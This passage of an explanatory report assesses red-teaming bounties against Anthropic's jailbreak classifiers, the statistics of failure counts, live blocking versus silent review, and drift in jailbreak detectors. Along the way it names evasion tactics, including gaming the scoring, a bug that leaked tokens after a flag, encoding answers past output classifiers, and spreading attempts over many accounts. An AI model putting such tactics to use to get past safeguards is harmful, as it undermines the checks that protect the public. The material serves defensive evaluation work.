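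The participants knew the system's architecture. For most of the programme they could also resubmit once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant's reports combined covered more than six.

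The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because they covered many topics. Sharma and colleagues therefore believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

One report seemed to contain answers to everything, but only because a bug let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this as a classifier failure. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

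Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported, which may have been too high. A bigger limitation is that the result applies to the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and was too strict to release.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version that covered only chemical weapons to the public for a week. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out those who didn't pass it. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with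 a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal and two not to be. It called the fourth borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The public round's result makes the absence of universal jailbreaks in the private round less reassuring. If people found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours in both rounds, there would still be about a 28% chance of finding none in the private round's 4,720 hours. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and questions differed, but it shows that finding none in that many hours is weak evidence of robustness.

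The public round was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers once it found a weakness.

### The systems of 2026

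When they tested the two-stage cascade and the final system with a probe, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on every question. They also gave the testers sample questions with the scoring lists. As in the test of the exchange classifier, a serious failure meant answers to more than five of the eight questions, and the intervals in the table rest on the same assumptions.

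| | Two-stage cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Red-team queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious failures | 5 | 1 |
| Failures per thousand queries | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 95% interval | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |
| Hours to find a serious failure | 33 on average | 30 |
| Attacks in the bounty that answered all eight questions in full | 0 | 0 |

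Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The final system had the lowest failure rate of those Cunningham and colleagues tested, but the counts are too small to confirm their description of it as the most robust. If the two systems in the table had the same true failure rate, the final one would have had at most one failure about half the time. Even if it were no better than the rebuilt 2025 system, which had 13 failures in 695,000 queries, it would have done this well about 15% of the time.

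In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that the bounty had missed, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but do not say whether the same experts attacked it.

Government testers had similar success with earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, red-teamers from the American and British AI security institutes found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers, some before deployment and some after.

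### What a count of failures can prove

A search that finds no universal jailbreak only limits how often people with the same skills, tools and rewards would find one, whereas finding even one proves that the system can be broken. A common rule of thumb is that if an event doesn't happen in n hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. For a search of 1,736 hours, that upper limit is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. That would be a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but much less of one for a well-funded group. Other people can also reuse a published jailbreak, at least until the developer blocks it.

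Hours of human work are also becoming a poor measure of effort. In October 2026, Anthropic reported comparing an automated red-teaming system it had built with the bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Anthropic's update does not give the absolute scores, so these results do not show that the system found a universal jailbreak. But they suggest that 1,736 hours of human effort is a modest test by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic also states in the update that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

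A check that sometimes fails can still prevent a good deal of harm if an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful tester, who got six of the ten questions answered in full. They give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process, and only partial information otherwise. If a process has ten steps and every one requires a detailed answer, the attacker gets all ten with a probability of

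0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because if it works on one step, it works on nearly all of them, so having many steps adds little protection. That is a good reason to count universal jailbreaks separately from partial ones, as these studies do.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

When a check blocks answers live, the attacker learns which attempts failed. If a streaming check cuts an answer off midway, the stopping point is also a clue to what triggered it. With a silent flag, the answer arrives whether or not the check flagged it, so the attacker cannot tell which attempts were detected. The disadvantage is that the attacker keeps the harmful answer.

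The same detection rate has very different effects in the two roles. Suppose a check catches 78% of harmful attempts, the rate at which Claude Fable 5's self-assessment agreed with a stronger classifier, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. If the check blocks live, at least one attempt gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%.

If it flags silently, the chance that it catches at least one of the ten is

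1 − 0.22¹⁰ > 99.9999%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a blind spot will keep using it. But under silent review, the attacker gets no sign that they have found one.

This helps explain why Anthropic uses self-assessment for later review rather than for live blocking, which it did poorly according to 凤凰网.

Whether it is better to block an answer or suspend the user later depends on the harm. An attacker may need only one full set of weapon instructions, so the operator has to block the answer. Someone who runs a fraud scheme through a chatbot needs it day after day, so suspending them after the first few conversations prevents most of the damage. Operators can also combine the two. Anthropic, for example, uses offline monitoring, access controls and safety training alongside its live classifiers.

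Live blocks also create a record that reviewers can use to find attackers. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. At that rate, the testers who found five serious failures in the cascade must have triggered at least 28,000 refusals, or about 5,700 for each failure. The cascade refused 0.036% of ordinary traffic, so the testers' refusal rate was more than 100 times as high. An operator who reviewed accounts with many refusals would have many chances to notice such an attacker.

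Attackers who keep trying are harder to identify when they spread their attempts over many accounts, the problem Brown and colleagues' monitor was designed for. Professionals in sensitive fields also trigger many refusals. The 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% of real chemistry conversations, so a chemist who uses the model often might look much like a red-teamer.

### How detectors fall behind

A detector can also get worse even if no one targets it, because the attacks people use change over time. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which templates worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to estimate which templates people would have chosen each day, and added a harmful request to each.

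One detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then tried retraining it every week, using these steps.

1. The current detector labels all the prompts that arrived during the week.
2. The researchers add these prompts and labels to the training data, without checking them.
3. They train a new detector on all the data so far and use it for the following week.

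The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks missed over the whole period at two false positive rates.

| Detector | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the detector's own labels worked as well as human ones. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. Most of each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the old detector to label them correctly.

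The method is less reliable when the detector starts out weaker. When it started with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. This is probably because any jailbreak the detector misses is labelled as harmless in the next training set. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computation, also gave worse results than not retraining.

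Self-training did not help the detector catch unfamiliar kinds of attack. Neither GCG nor AutoDAN was in its training data, so after retraining it caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers. The researchers' active monitor, which starts from harmful answers, caught 79% and 51%.

The monitor's performance stayed constant over the ten months, although nobody retrained it. This favours checks that use the target model's responses, because new jailbreaks may look different but still have to produce harmful answers. However, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. The attackers in Anthropic's public contest did know, and their most successful strategies included encoding the answers to get them past the output classifier.
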